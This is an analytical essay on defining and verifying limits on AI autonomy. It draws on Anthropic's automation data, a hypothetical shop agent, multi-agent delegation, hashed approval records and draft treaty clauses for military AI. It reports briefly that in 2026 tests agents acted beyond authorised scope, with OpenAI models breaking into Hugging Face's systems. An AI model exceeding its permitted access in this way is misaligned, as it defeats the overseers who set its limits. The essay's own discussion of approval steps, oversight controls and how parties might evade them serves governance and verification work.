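Anthropic used Claude to help rate how far Claude had automated the company's own work, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports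 that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its practices and to give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

The index is still a valuable disclosure, and the rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss as a rounding problem. Using the same scale for a ban would change Anthropic's incentives. The company faces no consequences today if a task moves from AL3 to AL4, but if a treaty prohibited AL4 in AI research, it would have reason to describe a few follow-up messages from an engineer as "close human direction", much as Tesla described its software as level 2. A ban that began at AL5 would be easier to define, but by Anthropic's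 figures it would not yet prohibit any of the work the company measured.

### One model at many levels

Suppose several AI developers pledge that no AI agent will operate above level 5 in the 2000 wording of the Sheridan–Verplank scale. An agent would then need a person's approval before it acts. The double charges at the online shop show what happens when someone tries to apply this limit.

A shop could use one model for three jobs. In customer service, the model suggests a refund and an employee decides whether to pay it, which is level 4. In software development, it proposes each code change and an engineer approves it, which is level 5. At night, it restarts the payment program after a crash and reports the restart in the morning, which is level 7. A pledge to ban "models above level 5" would either rule out this model for all three jobs or need an exception for the overnight restarts.

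An autonomy level describes a particular deployment of a model rather than the model itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of an agent built on one model can vary hugely with the tools and environment a developer gives it. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its usage data, describing autonomy as a result of the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user oversees it. The SAE levels similarly apply to a car's features rather than to the car.

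A deployment's level can also change while the agent is working. Say the engineer starts on the double charges at ten o'clock and approves each edit. By eleven, the first thirty edits have all been sensible, so the engineer turns on automatic approval, which moves the agent from level 5 to level 7. At noon, the engineer turns it off before the new version goes live. The agent has broken the pledge for an hour, and nobody outside the shop could have predicted this from the product's description.

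This is ordinary behaviour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action unless its user changes the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

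Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions either group missed. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because a person can run a program to see if it works, and Anthropic warns that the pattern may not hold in other fields.

Most of these unsupervised stretches are short, with the median turn lasting about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025, though the figure later fell a little. The agent can also lower its own level by stopping to ask for clarification, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

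The data come from one company and end in early 2026, so they may not describe current agents well. Still, they make it doubtful that the level in a product's certificate will match what happens in a given session. Products now offer many ways to change how much an agent does on its own. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists modes in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for planning first, pursuing a goal, working in the background and running on a schedule. A pledge could require developers to remove automatic approval, but many users who had chosen that setting would object, and some would switch to a product without the restriction.

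### What one approval covers

Now suppose the engineer approves a plan instead of individual edits. The plan is: "Find the cause of the double charges, correct it and clean up the affected records." At step 90 of 140, the agent deletes 6,000 payment records it identified as duplicates, but 200 of them belong to customers who bought the same thing twice.

If the plan counts as the decision, the agent was at level 5, because a person approved it, but if each step counts as a decision, the deletion was at level 7 or higher. The same ambiguity arises when an officer approves a ten-minute engagement instead of each shot, but the problem is worse with agents. The officer knows that the weapon will fire, whereas the engineer could not have known about the deletion, because the agent decided on it only after reading the records.

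Longer tasks seem to receive less human attention per step. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on very simple tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones. These figures may be too high, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

A pledge could require human approval for every step an agent takes. Anthropic advises governments against this because it would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and would lose from such a rule, but the number of decisions involved supports its position. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its own research and engineering agents. At ten seconds per decision, human review would have taken about 2.8 million hours, or more than 17,000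 people working full time that month. Anthropic instead has software check every action before it takes effect.

Requiring approval only for certain kinds of action is more practical. Anthropic's usage study classed 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, the 140 steps would include about one irreversible action, and an engineer could easily spend two minutes reviewing it. The rate varies widely between tasks, however, and an agent that deletes old files all day would need many more approvals.

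The rule should work even if the agent fails to recognise the important step. An agent that classifies removing duplicates as routine tidying won't ask for approval. The shop could set up its database to block any deletion without a code that only the engineer can supply. The agent would then have to stop at step 90.

### Agents that direct other agents

The shop later replaces its single coding agent with a group. For the repair, a lead agent assigns one agent to search the payment records, another to write the correction and a third to test it. Before the records agent deletes anything, it must ask the lead agent, which agrees within a second.

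The records agent can be classed as level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because its "user" approved the action and the scale allows a user to be an AI. The pledge is clearer on this point because the original Sheridan–Verplank levels refer to a human. Nobody at the shop approved the deletion, so the arrangement breaks the pledge. But a developer who tested only the records agent would find that it always waits for permission.

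Zheng and colleagues avoid this mistake by grading the whole group. In one of ExxonMobil's systems, a supervising agent passes work to others that find gaps in data, diagnose the cause and repair them. Each of these agents is at C3, but together they can turn "find and fix data gaps" into a full plan and carry it out, so the system is at C4. A ban also needs to be based on the level of the whole group, because otherwise a developer could split one prohibited agent into several permitted ones.

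Deciding where the group ends is harder. If the shop's lead agent asks an agent at the payment company to cancel the duplicate charges, two firms with different settings are involved. The shop may have required a person's approval for refunds when the payment company didn't, or each may assume that the other did. A clause could count only a person's approval and prohibit agents from granting permissions they don't have themselves. The request would also need to include a record of who approved it. ExxonMobil's system similarly passes the human user's identity through the supervising agent to each tool.

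Osmani treats the number and organisation of agents as a separate axis of autonomy. It ranges from one agent doing one job to a coordinating program that continuously assigns jobs from a queue, with people stepping in only when something fails. With such a program, the engineer might never have asked for the double charges to be fixed. The program would have found a customer's complaint in the queue, and the engineer would have given the initial approval months earlier by switching the program on.

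### Rebuilding an agent from open weights

The approval step is usually in the software around the model. This software receives each action the model proposes and either runs it or asks the user first. Anyone who has the model's weights can write different software that omits this step. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate a multi-step agent with a two-line loop, in which one line checks whether to continue and the other carries out the next step. A real agent needs much more code, but leaving out the request for approval makes it simpler to build.

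Suppose the shop had downloaded a model from a developer that signed the pledge. The developer's own product is certified and waits for approval before acting, but the shop's programmer connects the model to the payment database and lets the agent run without approval. The certificate doesn't apply, because the tools and environment have changed, and the developer may never learn that the shop exists. Only a rule that binds the shop would cover this deployment, because the pledge binds only developers.

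Keeping a model's weights private gives its developer only limited help in checking how autonomously customers use it. Anthropic runs Claude on its own computers and sees the requests its customers send, but it can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one session or see whether a person reviews the results later. A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse service to a customer who breaks a rule, which is an important advantage, but it often has to rely on that customer's account of who approved what.

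### A level for each deployment and action

In 2026 tests, agents also acted beyond the scope their operators had authorised. OpenAI models, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent can therefore operate at a different level from the one its deployer permits.

Defenders of levels can answer much of this. They need not grade models at all. They can assign a level to each deployment and each type of action, and make someone responsible for keeping it true. For the shop, using the 2000 wording of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, the result might look like this:

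| Action | Highest permitted level | What keeps it true |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code and payment records | 7 | The agent's account can read but not change them |
| Editing and testing a copy of the shop | 7 | The copy has no connection to real payments |
| Putting a new version live | 5 | The release program needs the engineer's code |
| Deleting or changing payment records | 5 | The database needs the engineer's code |
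| Giving any agent more access | 1 | Only a human administrator can do it |

This deals with most of the difficulties. The limits apply whatever else the model is used for. Turning on automatic approval in the coding agent doesn't unlock the database, and approving a plan doesn't approve a deletion. A group of agents faces the same locks as a single agent. Because the limits apply to the shop, it still has to meet them if it builds its own agent from open weights. To exceed its authority, an agent would have to defeat the database's security as well as ignore an instruction, although a capable one might succeed.

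ExxonMobil already runs systems in roughly this way. Zheng and colleagues report that the company lets its C4 data agents work only at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. The company allows it only to give advice, because a wrongly sized part is hard to replace once it is down a well. The company can raise or lower a permitted level without reassessing the agent's capability. Both examples come from the company that wrote the framework, and nobody has yet compared the framework's results with those of a simpler rule.

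Zhu and colleagues make a related argument that levels clarify who is accountable. Under their scale, a user who organises the work and checks the results is responsible for it, and that responsibility moves to the system as supervision ends. A treaty should instead hold a named person or organisation responsible at every level, including the highest, because an AI agent can't pay compensation or appear before a court. The British law commissions also found that the driving levels did not settle who should answer for a crash.

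A level in such a scheme is mostly a summary. The list of actions and the controls on them are what constrain the agent, and a drafter could replace "5" with "only after a named person has approved it" without losing anything. The numbers are still convenient when a company has hundreds of agents to review and the reviewers include lawyers and managers as well as engineers.

The reply also depends on whoever is responsible for the level wanting it to stay accurate. The shop has good reason to leave the locks in place because it loses money if its agent corrupts the payment records. But a military command that can act faster without an approval step has reason to remove it, and the officer responsible for the level may report to the commander who wants it changed.

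## Checking whether a party has stayed within the limit

A military command that removes an approval step has reason to hide the change. Suppose three armies buy the same attack drone under a treaty that bans anything above level 5 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale. In the first army, the drone proposes a target and waits for an officer's approval, as level 5 requires. In the second, someone has changed a software setting so that the drone attacks and reports afterwards, which is level 7. In the third, the setting is correct, but the officer approves every proposal without looking at it. All three armies' drones have identical hardware, so an inspector could not tell the armies apart by looking at the drones.

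### What an outsider can see

Inspectors have had to tell lookalike weapons apart before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built equipment that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads emitted (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). AI has no equivalent physical test, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce proof that experts would generally accept.

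Inspecting the software is not a promising substitute. Altmann (2024), a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, argues in *Verification Is Possible* that armies would find it far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, the owner could load a different version after the inspectors left. He concludes that it is almost impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check because bomb bays and guns are visible. However, around 40 countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon.

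More evidence becomes available once an army uses the weapon. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests several clues, each with a limitation:

- **Speed:** A weapon may react faster than a person could, if sensors are close enough to record it.
- **Numbers:** Hundreds of drones that adapt to events together probably don't have an operator each. But drones that fly to preset coordinates can look similar.
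- **Wreckage:** A drone with no means of receiving remote commands probably acted alone, and one without a specialised AI chip probably didn't. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Speed and numbers are most informative together. Suppose 200 drones hit 200 moving vehicles within a minute, and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each target. Approving them all in that minute would take 34 officers, which a large army could supply. If the vehicles scattered and all the drones switched to new targets within three seconds, no number of officers could approve the changes in time.

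In most cases, it will be less clear whether a party has stayed within the limit. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. Sealed records of the attack would have given investigators better evidence than an allegation and a denial.

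### Which parts of a clause are easiest to check

The terms of a clause differ greatly in how easily an outsider can check them. This table ranks four common ones, from easiest to hardest:

| Part of the clause | What could show a breach | How a party could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits on area and flight time | Radar tracks, witnesses, or wreckage in the wrong place | Deny owning the weapon |
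| 2. An approval step | A record of each attack | Switch the step off after a demonstration, or leave some weapons out of the records |
| 3. Time allowed for approval or veto | Times in the same record, and sometimes the speed of the attack | Start the clock before the officer has the information |
| 4. Quality of judgement | What was on the officer's screen, test results, refusals, and testimony from staff | Let the timer run without reading the file |

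A rival can collect evidence about a drone's area of operation and flight time without the other side's permission. For instance, engineers who recover a drone can estimate its maximum flight time from its battery or fuel tank. Evidence about whether a human approved an action comes mostly from the party under suspicion, and evidence about whether that person exercised judgement also needs interpretation. Two rivals who expect little cooperation should therefore rely heavily on limits stated in kilometres and minutes, even if they also specify a level of automation.

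A strike in Iran shows that an approval record might reveal little about judgement. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that blamed old data in the Maven targeting system, which still listed the site as a military compound. If an officer approved that strike, a complete and accurate record would show compliance with a level 5 limit.

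### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) gives the most detailed answer to the problem of identical hardware, which is to check attacks afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots. They would require a human decision for each use of force, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells.

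Their method relies on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. For a remotely operated drone, the system would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Each of them has to guard a physical key that holds their code, and the weapon will not work without the keys.
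2. A device called a "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of this record and the time of the order to attack.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the drone. That box also stores the time of firing and a hash of the drone's own data.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and times, and check that the boxes still work.
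5. Months later, the organisation asks for the full record of a particular attack. It calculates the hash again and compares the result with the one it already holds.

The time of the order must be earlier than the time of firing. The station's hash in the drone's box also shows that the drone and station were in contact. In Altmann's 2024 version of the proposal, a drone that destroys itself in its attack would first send its data to the station.

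The state keeps the videos and other records. The treaty organisation has only hashes and times, so a spy who broke into its database would learn nothing useful about weapons or tactics. Altmann expects the organisation to wait until a record no longer matters to the fighting before checking it, probably not much longer than a year. It could choose attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious. Armies already record remote attacks routinely, so he considers the extra cost negligible. He sees political will as the main obstacle.

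ICRAC's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* later promoted the paper to counter the claim that a ban would be unverifiable. The paper does show that checking is possible in principle, but the records would leave four things unproved:

- **That the record was true when the station made it.** A hash shows that nobody has changed a file since. If an army fed a staged video into the system, the hash would faithfully seal the staged video.
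- **Who gave the order.** Gubrud and Altmann accept that this is difficult to prove. An officer could lend someone a key.
- **That every weapon was in the system.** A drone that the army never registered has no glass box.
- **That the officer exercised judgement.** The record can show what was on the screen and for how long, but not whether the officer thought about it.

Altmann acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically studied how a state might cheat. One obvious method is to withhold or destroy incriminating records. A drafter can reduce the incentive to do this by treating a missing record, or a refusal to produce one, as a breach in itself.

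### Approval records for AI agents

Developers of AI agents are working on similar records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes hashing approval requests, messages between agents and the details of each action, then storing the hashes where the company that runs the agents can't alter them. It warns that a hash does not establish who wrote a record, whether anyone authorised the action or whether the contents are true.

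Digital signatures can show that someone's key granted authority and that each agent passed that authority on to the next. Some systems also let each agent narrow the permission but never widen it. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a valid signature doesn't show that the person intended a particular action. If the online shop's engineer had signed the repair plan, every signature would still have been valid when the agent deleted the 200 genuine payments. More cryptography cannot solve this problem, and the paper recommends either involving a person in consequential actions, as the shop's database lock would, or proving mathematically that an action falls within the original instruction.

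### How many records to check

Inspectors can't watch the video of every attack, so they would need to take a sample. If a share *p* of the records is in breach, the chance that one random record is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* records are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, the inspectors need to reduce the chance of an all-clean sample to 5%:

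**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

| Share of records in breach | Records to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If each record takes an hour to examine, one inspector needs about seven and a half working weeks for 299 records and about 75 weeks for 2,995. The number of records needed hardly depends on the total number of attacks, as long as that total is much larger than the sample.

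Finding no breaches in a sample of 299 attacks doesn't prove that there were none. If an army made 100,000 attacks and 100 of them (0.1%) had no approval, the sample would have only a 26% chance of including any of those 100.

The calculation also depends on three assumptions:

- **The records are complete.** If the army leaves out all its unapproved attacks, the inspectors will find nothing even if they read the whole file. They could compare the number of records with the number of munitions used, or look for the record that matches a recovered wreck.
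- **The selection is random.** The inspectors have to choose the records, and only after they hold the hashes. An army that chose for them would offer clean ones.
- **The inspectors recognise a breach when they see one.** If they recognise only half, a 1% breach rate is effectively 0.5%, and they need 598 records instead of 299.

The third assumption is reasonable for a missing approval but much weaker for careless judgement. Honest faults can also make violations harder to detect. If broken equipment spoils 0.2% of records, an army can blame the same equipment for a further 0.1%. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

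Sampling is a poor way to find one very serious breach. If one attack in 10,000 was unlawful, inspectors would have to examine 9,500 records for a 95% chance of finding it. A treaty therefore also needs a right to demand the record of a specific attack, which the victims can often identify.

### Inspecting a rival, a company or oneself

The same records are worth more to some inspectors than to others:

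| Setting | What the inspector can see | What can follow a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state inspects a rival | What the treaty allows, plus its own intelligence | Protests, sanctions or leaving the treaty | Each side fears revealing military secrets |
| A regulator inspects a company | Whatever the law lets it demand | Fines or the loss of a licence | The company understands its system better |
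| A company checks its own pledge | Everything | Whatever its managers decide | The inspectors work for the people they inspect |

Compliance is hardest to check between rival states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Rules on computing in data centres would go from unverifiable to verifiable in the same period, because data centres stay in one place and use chips that inspectors can count. Weapons move around, and information that proves compliance may also help an enemy defeat them.

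Verification methods designed for data centres could help with military software that runs there, such as a program that lists targets, but they have gaps. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and many military programs need far less computing power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every running copy. They suggest keeping the model's weights inside a closely watched data centre, which is impossible once anyone can download them. Monitoring there would also reveal the list of targets but not whether an officer read it.

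Past arms control agreements give little reason to expect rivals to accept strict inspection. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

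A regulator has more power, as California's vehicle department had over Tesla. Newer methods may also reduce the conflict over secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit organisation OpenMined. The parties inspected the same code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. A regulator could use this method to count a company's approvals that took less than 60 seconds, and receive only the total. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China made a determined effort to break it.

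A company that checks itself could examine every record, but it has the least reason to report what it finds. Baker and colleagues cite press reports that leading AI companies have at times fallen short of their safety commitments and suppressed whistleblowers. A company could make its pledge more credible by letting an outside auditor draw the sample and by publishing the result, whatever it is.

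Whistleblowers and interviews are useful in all three settings, and they are among the few sources of evidence about judgement. The allegations about Lavender, for example, came from people who said they had used it. Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods can reliably expose small AI deployments, which few people need to know about. A command that reviews thousands of targets has many more potential witnesses, though they take a serious risk by speaking.

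### What an unverifiable promise can do

States keep some promises that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect even though the bans have no compliance measures. A promise can also influence what an army does long before any attack. If a government has promised prior approval, its procurement officials can refuse to buy a drone that lacks the approval step, its instructors can teach officers to use that step, and an officer ordered to switch it off can cite the rule.

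A promise also gives other countries grounds for complaint. The Convention on Cluster Munitions attracted 111 signatories, and Wan and colleagues argue that it damages the reputation of countries that use these weapons. The effect is limited, since Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly. A complaint needs a definite rule, which the Trump–Xi understanding doesn't provide.

The main objection is that an unverifiable ban restrains only governments that would comply without being checked. Altmann argues that it may not restrain even them for long, because a government that fears secret cheating has reason to cheat as well. The ban on dumdum bullets is weak evidence against this, since an army gains little by using them, whereas drone swarms that attack without waiting for approval could win a battle.

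The objection is therefore weaker where a government would want the restraint anyway. A president has good reasons not to let software launch nuclear weapons, whatever a rival does, so an honest party loses very little by keeping to the 2024 statement, even if the other side is lying. But an honest party could lose pilots by keeping a promise to require approval for each shot in air combat, because waiting for approval slows its side down. For that kind of promise, a government should insist on records it can check, or on limits it can observe with its own radar.

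## Three draft clauses tested on the same cases

A drafter who wanted to keep AI from being autonomous in major military actions, the aim Bessent described, could base the rule on a level of automation, a named decision or a function. The three clauses below illustrate one approach each. No government has proposed them.

**Draft A: a level**

> No party may use an AI system at level 7 or above on the 2000 wording of the Sheridan–Verplank scale in a major military action.

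**Draft B: named decisions**

> 1. An AI system may not attack a target, order an attack or launch a nuclear weapon until an authorised person has approved that act.
> 2. The approval counts only if the person has studied the evidence for at least 60 seconds, has seen one source that does not depend on the system's own classification, and has identified the particular target. It expires after 30 minutes.
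> 3. Only a person may give an approval. An AI system may pass an approval on unchanged, but may not grant or widen one.

**Draft C: a function**

> 1. This clause covers any system of components that together can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks.
> 2. A party may not use such a system if the party cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack.
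> 3. A party that uses such a system must keep it under a responsible chain of command; limit its target types, area, duration and number of attacks; ensure that only a person can materially change those limits; and be able to deactivate it in time.

Draft A permits prior approval (level 5) and a veto window (level 6). It keeps Bessent's word "major", so the parties could dispute whether any given case is major. To test the rest of the wording, this section assumes both parties accept that all six cases are major and involve AI.

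Draft B replaces "major" with a list of acts. Its figures of 60 seconds and 30 minutes are only examples.

Draft C follows the UN elements and takes most of its wording from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons. Two phrases come from later changes by the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he replaced "functionally integrated" with "operate together" because delegations understood the older term differently. He also preferred "material" to words like "substantially", which he thought too ambiguous. The rolling text forbids uses whose effects a party cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). Draft C leaves out those quoted words so that it can forbid more than existing law does, but without them it gives no standard for how well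 a party must anticipate effects.

### Six cases and the outcomes a drafter would want

A drafter should decide what outcome each case should have before testing the wording. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever their favourite draft produces. All the details in these cases are invented.

1. **Close-in missile defence.** Eight missiles are 50 seconds away from a ship on the open sea. The ship's system fires at each one as soon as it classifies it, and the crew can stop it at any time. The drafter wants this *allowed*, because waiting would probably kill the crew and a wrong shot is unlikely to hit anyone.
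2. **A radar-hunting loitering munition.** It searches 400 square kilometres, including a town, for two hours and dives into the first radar that matches a stored signal. The crew can recall it but don't learn which radar it has found. The drafter wants this *forbidden*, because nobody checks what is next to the radar.
3. **A target-recommendation system.** Two officers share 600 proposals an hour, which gives them 12 seconds for each. The drafter wants this *forbidden* at that pace, because the officers can't catch many of the program's mistakes.
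4. **A planning agent.** At dawn, a commander approves a plan to destroy enemy artillery north of a river, and an AI agent drafts orders for an officer to send. At noon, staff give the agent an account that can send orders directly to armed drones. By one o'clock it has sent three drones to attack guns that it found after dawn. The drafter wants these attacks *forbidden*, because no person considered those targets.
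5. **An agent that delegates.** An officer properly reviews and approves an agent's strike on an ammunition depot. The agent divides the work among other agents. One of them sees a lorry leaving the depot and asks the first agent for permission to attack it, which it gives. The command had limited the agents to three attacks on military stores and vehicles within five kilometres. The drafter wants the attack on the lorry *forbidden*, because the officer approved only the depot.
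6. **An automatic nuclear response.** Software launches missiles at preset targets if its sensors report a nuclear attack. The drafter wants this *forbidden*, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war that nobody chose.

### Where states would disagree

Few governments would object to protecting the ship, but they would dispute how much else could be called self-protection. In the expert group's final session, Czechia warned against a description that would automatically include air and missile defences or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated that people may authorise mission parameters in advance and let a weapon act alone within them, including for self-protection and navigation.

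They would disagree more about the loitering munition. Ireland told the United Nations expert group that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer and farther a system operates. A state that owns these munitions would reply that they attack only military equipment.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives some support to that reply. It proposed restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and military radars. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers yesterday may be carrying schoolchildren today. But the rule concerns what the munition targets and doesn't protect a family living next door to the target.

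On target recommendation, Australia understood that the UN text was not meant to capture decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon. An army that uses a target-recommendation program would go further and argue that its officers make every decision. The drafter would answer that 12 seconds isn't enough for a decision worth protecting, but an army with thousands of targets and few officers won't accept that easily.

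The planning agent raises the question of whether a person who chooses a category of targets also chooses the targets in it. Delegates argued about this at length. Bangladesh wanted the UN text to refer to "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have determined each one. Mexico proposed deleting "group of". In den Bosch kept "specific group of targets", but stated on the record that a category alone does not count. On his reading, "enemy artillery north of a river" is a category, and the agent selected the guns. A commander might well answer that armies have always given subordinates such orders.

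Washington and Beijing have come closest to agreement on the nuclear case, with their 2024 statement on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A government that wanted an automatic system could still claim that its leader made "the decision" by switching the system on a year earlier. China's no-first-use policy wouldn't rule out such a system either, because an automatic response to a real attack would comply with it. The Pentagon expected China to keep many of its nuclear weapons at higher readiness by 2030, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. If both sides can launch faster, leaders may have less time to check a warning and may find automation more attractive.

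### The results

The quoted words in the table are the ones that decide each case.

| Case | Wanted | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Allowed | **Unclear:** "level 7" applies if each shot is a decision, but not if the whole engagement is | **Forbidden:** "at least 60 seconds" | **Allowed:** the crew can "deactivate it in time" and have set its limits |
| Loitering munition | Forbidden | **Forbidden:** "level 7 or above" | **Forbidden:** nobody "identified the particular target" | **Unclear:** "anticipate and limit" |
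| Target recommendation | Forbidden | **Allowed:** level 5 is below "level 7" | **Forbidden:** "at least 60 seconds" | **Allowed:** it doesn't attack "without human intervention" |
| Planning agent | Forbidden | **Unclear:** "level 7" applies if each order is a decision, but not if the plan is | **Forbidden:** nobody "approved that act" | **Unclear:** "anticipate and limit" |
| Delegating agent | Forbidden | **Forbidden:** "level 7 or above", since no human approved the attack on the lorry | **Forbidden:** an AI system "may not grant or widen" an approval | **Allowed:** the lorry is within the "types of target, area, duration and number of attacks" |
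| Nuclear response | Forbidden | **Forbidden:** "level 7 or above" | **Forbidden:** no person "approved that act" | **Unclear:** "selecting" |

Draft B gives the result the drafter wants in five of the six cases, Draft A in three and Draft C in one. These scores make Draft B look better than it is, because the drafter wants a prohibition in five of the cases and a clause banning all military AI would also score five.

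A more demanding test is to find the easiest change that would make a forbidden system lawful, then ask whether that change removes the reason for forbidding it.

### Draft A and the countdown

Under Draft A, the easiest change would be for the munition's manufacturer to add a radio message to the crew, identifying the radar it has found, ten seconds before it dives. The crew would then have a restricted time to veto the attack, which is level 6. If they are busy or the enemy jams the radio, the munition attacks anyway.

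The same change would legalise the nuclear system. Its designers could have it announce a launch and wait five minutes for the president to cancel. If the president were asleep, dead or cut off by a broken cable, it would launch the missiles. This is Draft A's worst failure, and it results from the threshold itself rather than from careless wording.

Lowering the threshold to ban level 6 would close that gap, but it would also forbid the ship from firing at incoming missiles under a veto window. The ship's defence and the nuclear countdown can both be at level 6, so no single threshold can allow one and forbid the other. A drafter who prefers levels would need a separate limit for each kind of decision, and the result would be close to Draft B.

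Draft A gives two unclear results because it doesn't define what counts as one decision. A party can count either the shot or the engagement, and either the order or the plan. Adding the sentence "Each attack on a separate target is a separate decision" could fix this. Draft A would then forbid the planning agent's attacks, as the drafter wants, but it would also forbid the ship's defence unless the crew had a veto over each shot.

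### Draft C and the missing figures

Draft C works best for the ship because it regulates the defence system instead of banning it, and so needs no exception. It is also the closest of the three to a text that the United States and China have both accepted, which matters a great deal if the aim is to get states to sign.

Draft C first runs into trouble with the munition, because it requires limits on area and duration but gives no figures. The army can comply with paragraph 3 by writing "400 square kilometres, two hours, radars only" in the order, which describes what the munition already does. The army's own lawyers then decide whether it can "anticipate and limit" the effects. They would say that the warhead is small and that radars are military, while a critic would point to the risk to the town.

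Adding the ICRC's proposals to Draft C wouldn't change the result for this munition, because the munition doesn't target people and a military radar is a military objective by nature.

For target recommendation, Draft C has an advantage that the table doesn't show. The clause doesn't cover a program that only sends a list to pilots. But if the program connects to a gun that could fire without the officers, the components together are "capable" of attacking alone, and the army must set limits even while the officers still approve each shot. A commander couldn't avoid the clause by pointing to the current software setting, though the clause still wouldn't give the officers more than 12 seconds.

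The planning agent comes under Draft C at noon, when it gains access to the drones. Paragraph 3 doesn't prevent this, because a person granted the access. The drafter could add the rolling text's duty to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects or attacks targets. The staff would then have to stop and ask a lawyer before creating the account.

The nuclear result is the most worrying. People selected the targets years ago and the software chooses the moment to strike, so a government could argue that the software doesn't select targets and is outside Draft C. Delegates met a similar problem with weapons that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch proposed adding "and the moment of engagement", so that a weapon would fall outside the description only if people had determined both the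 targets and the time. With that wording, Draft C would cover the nuclear system, though the parties could still argue about whether its effects were limited.

The UN elements do not help here because they belong to a convention on conventional weapons. A drafter who copies them into an agreement between two nuclear powers has to extend them deliberately.

### Draft B and the ship

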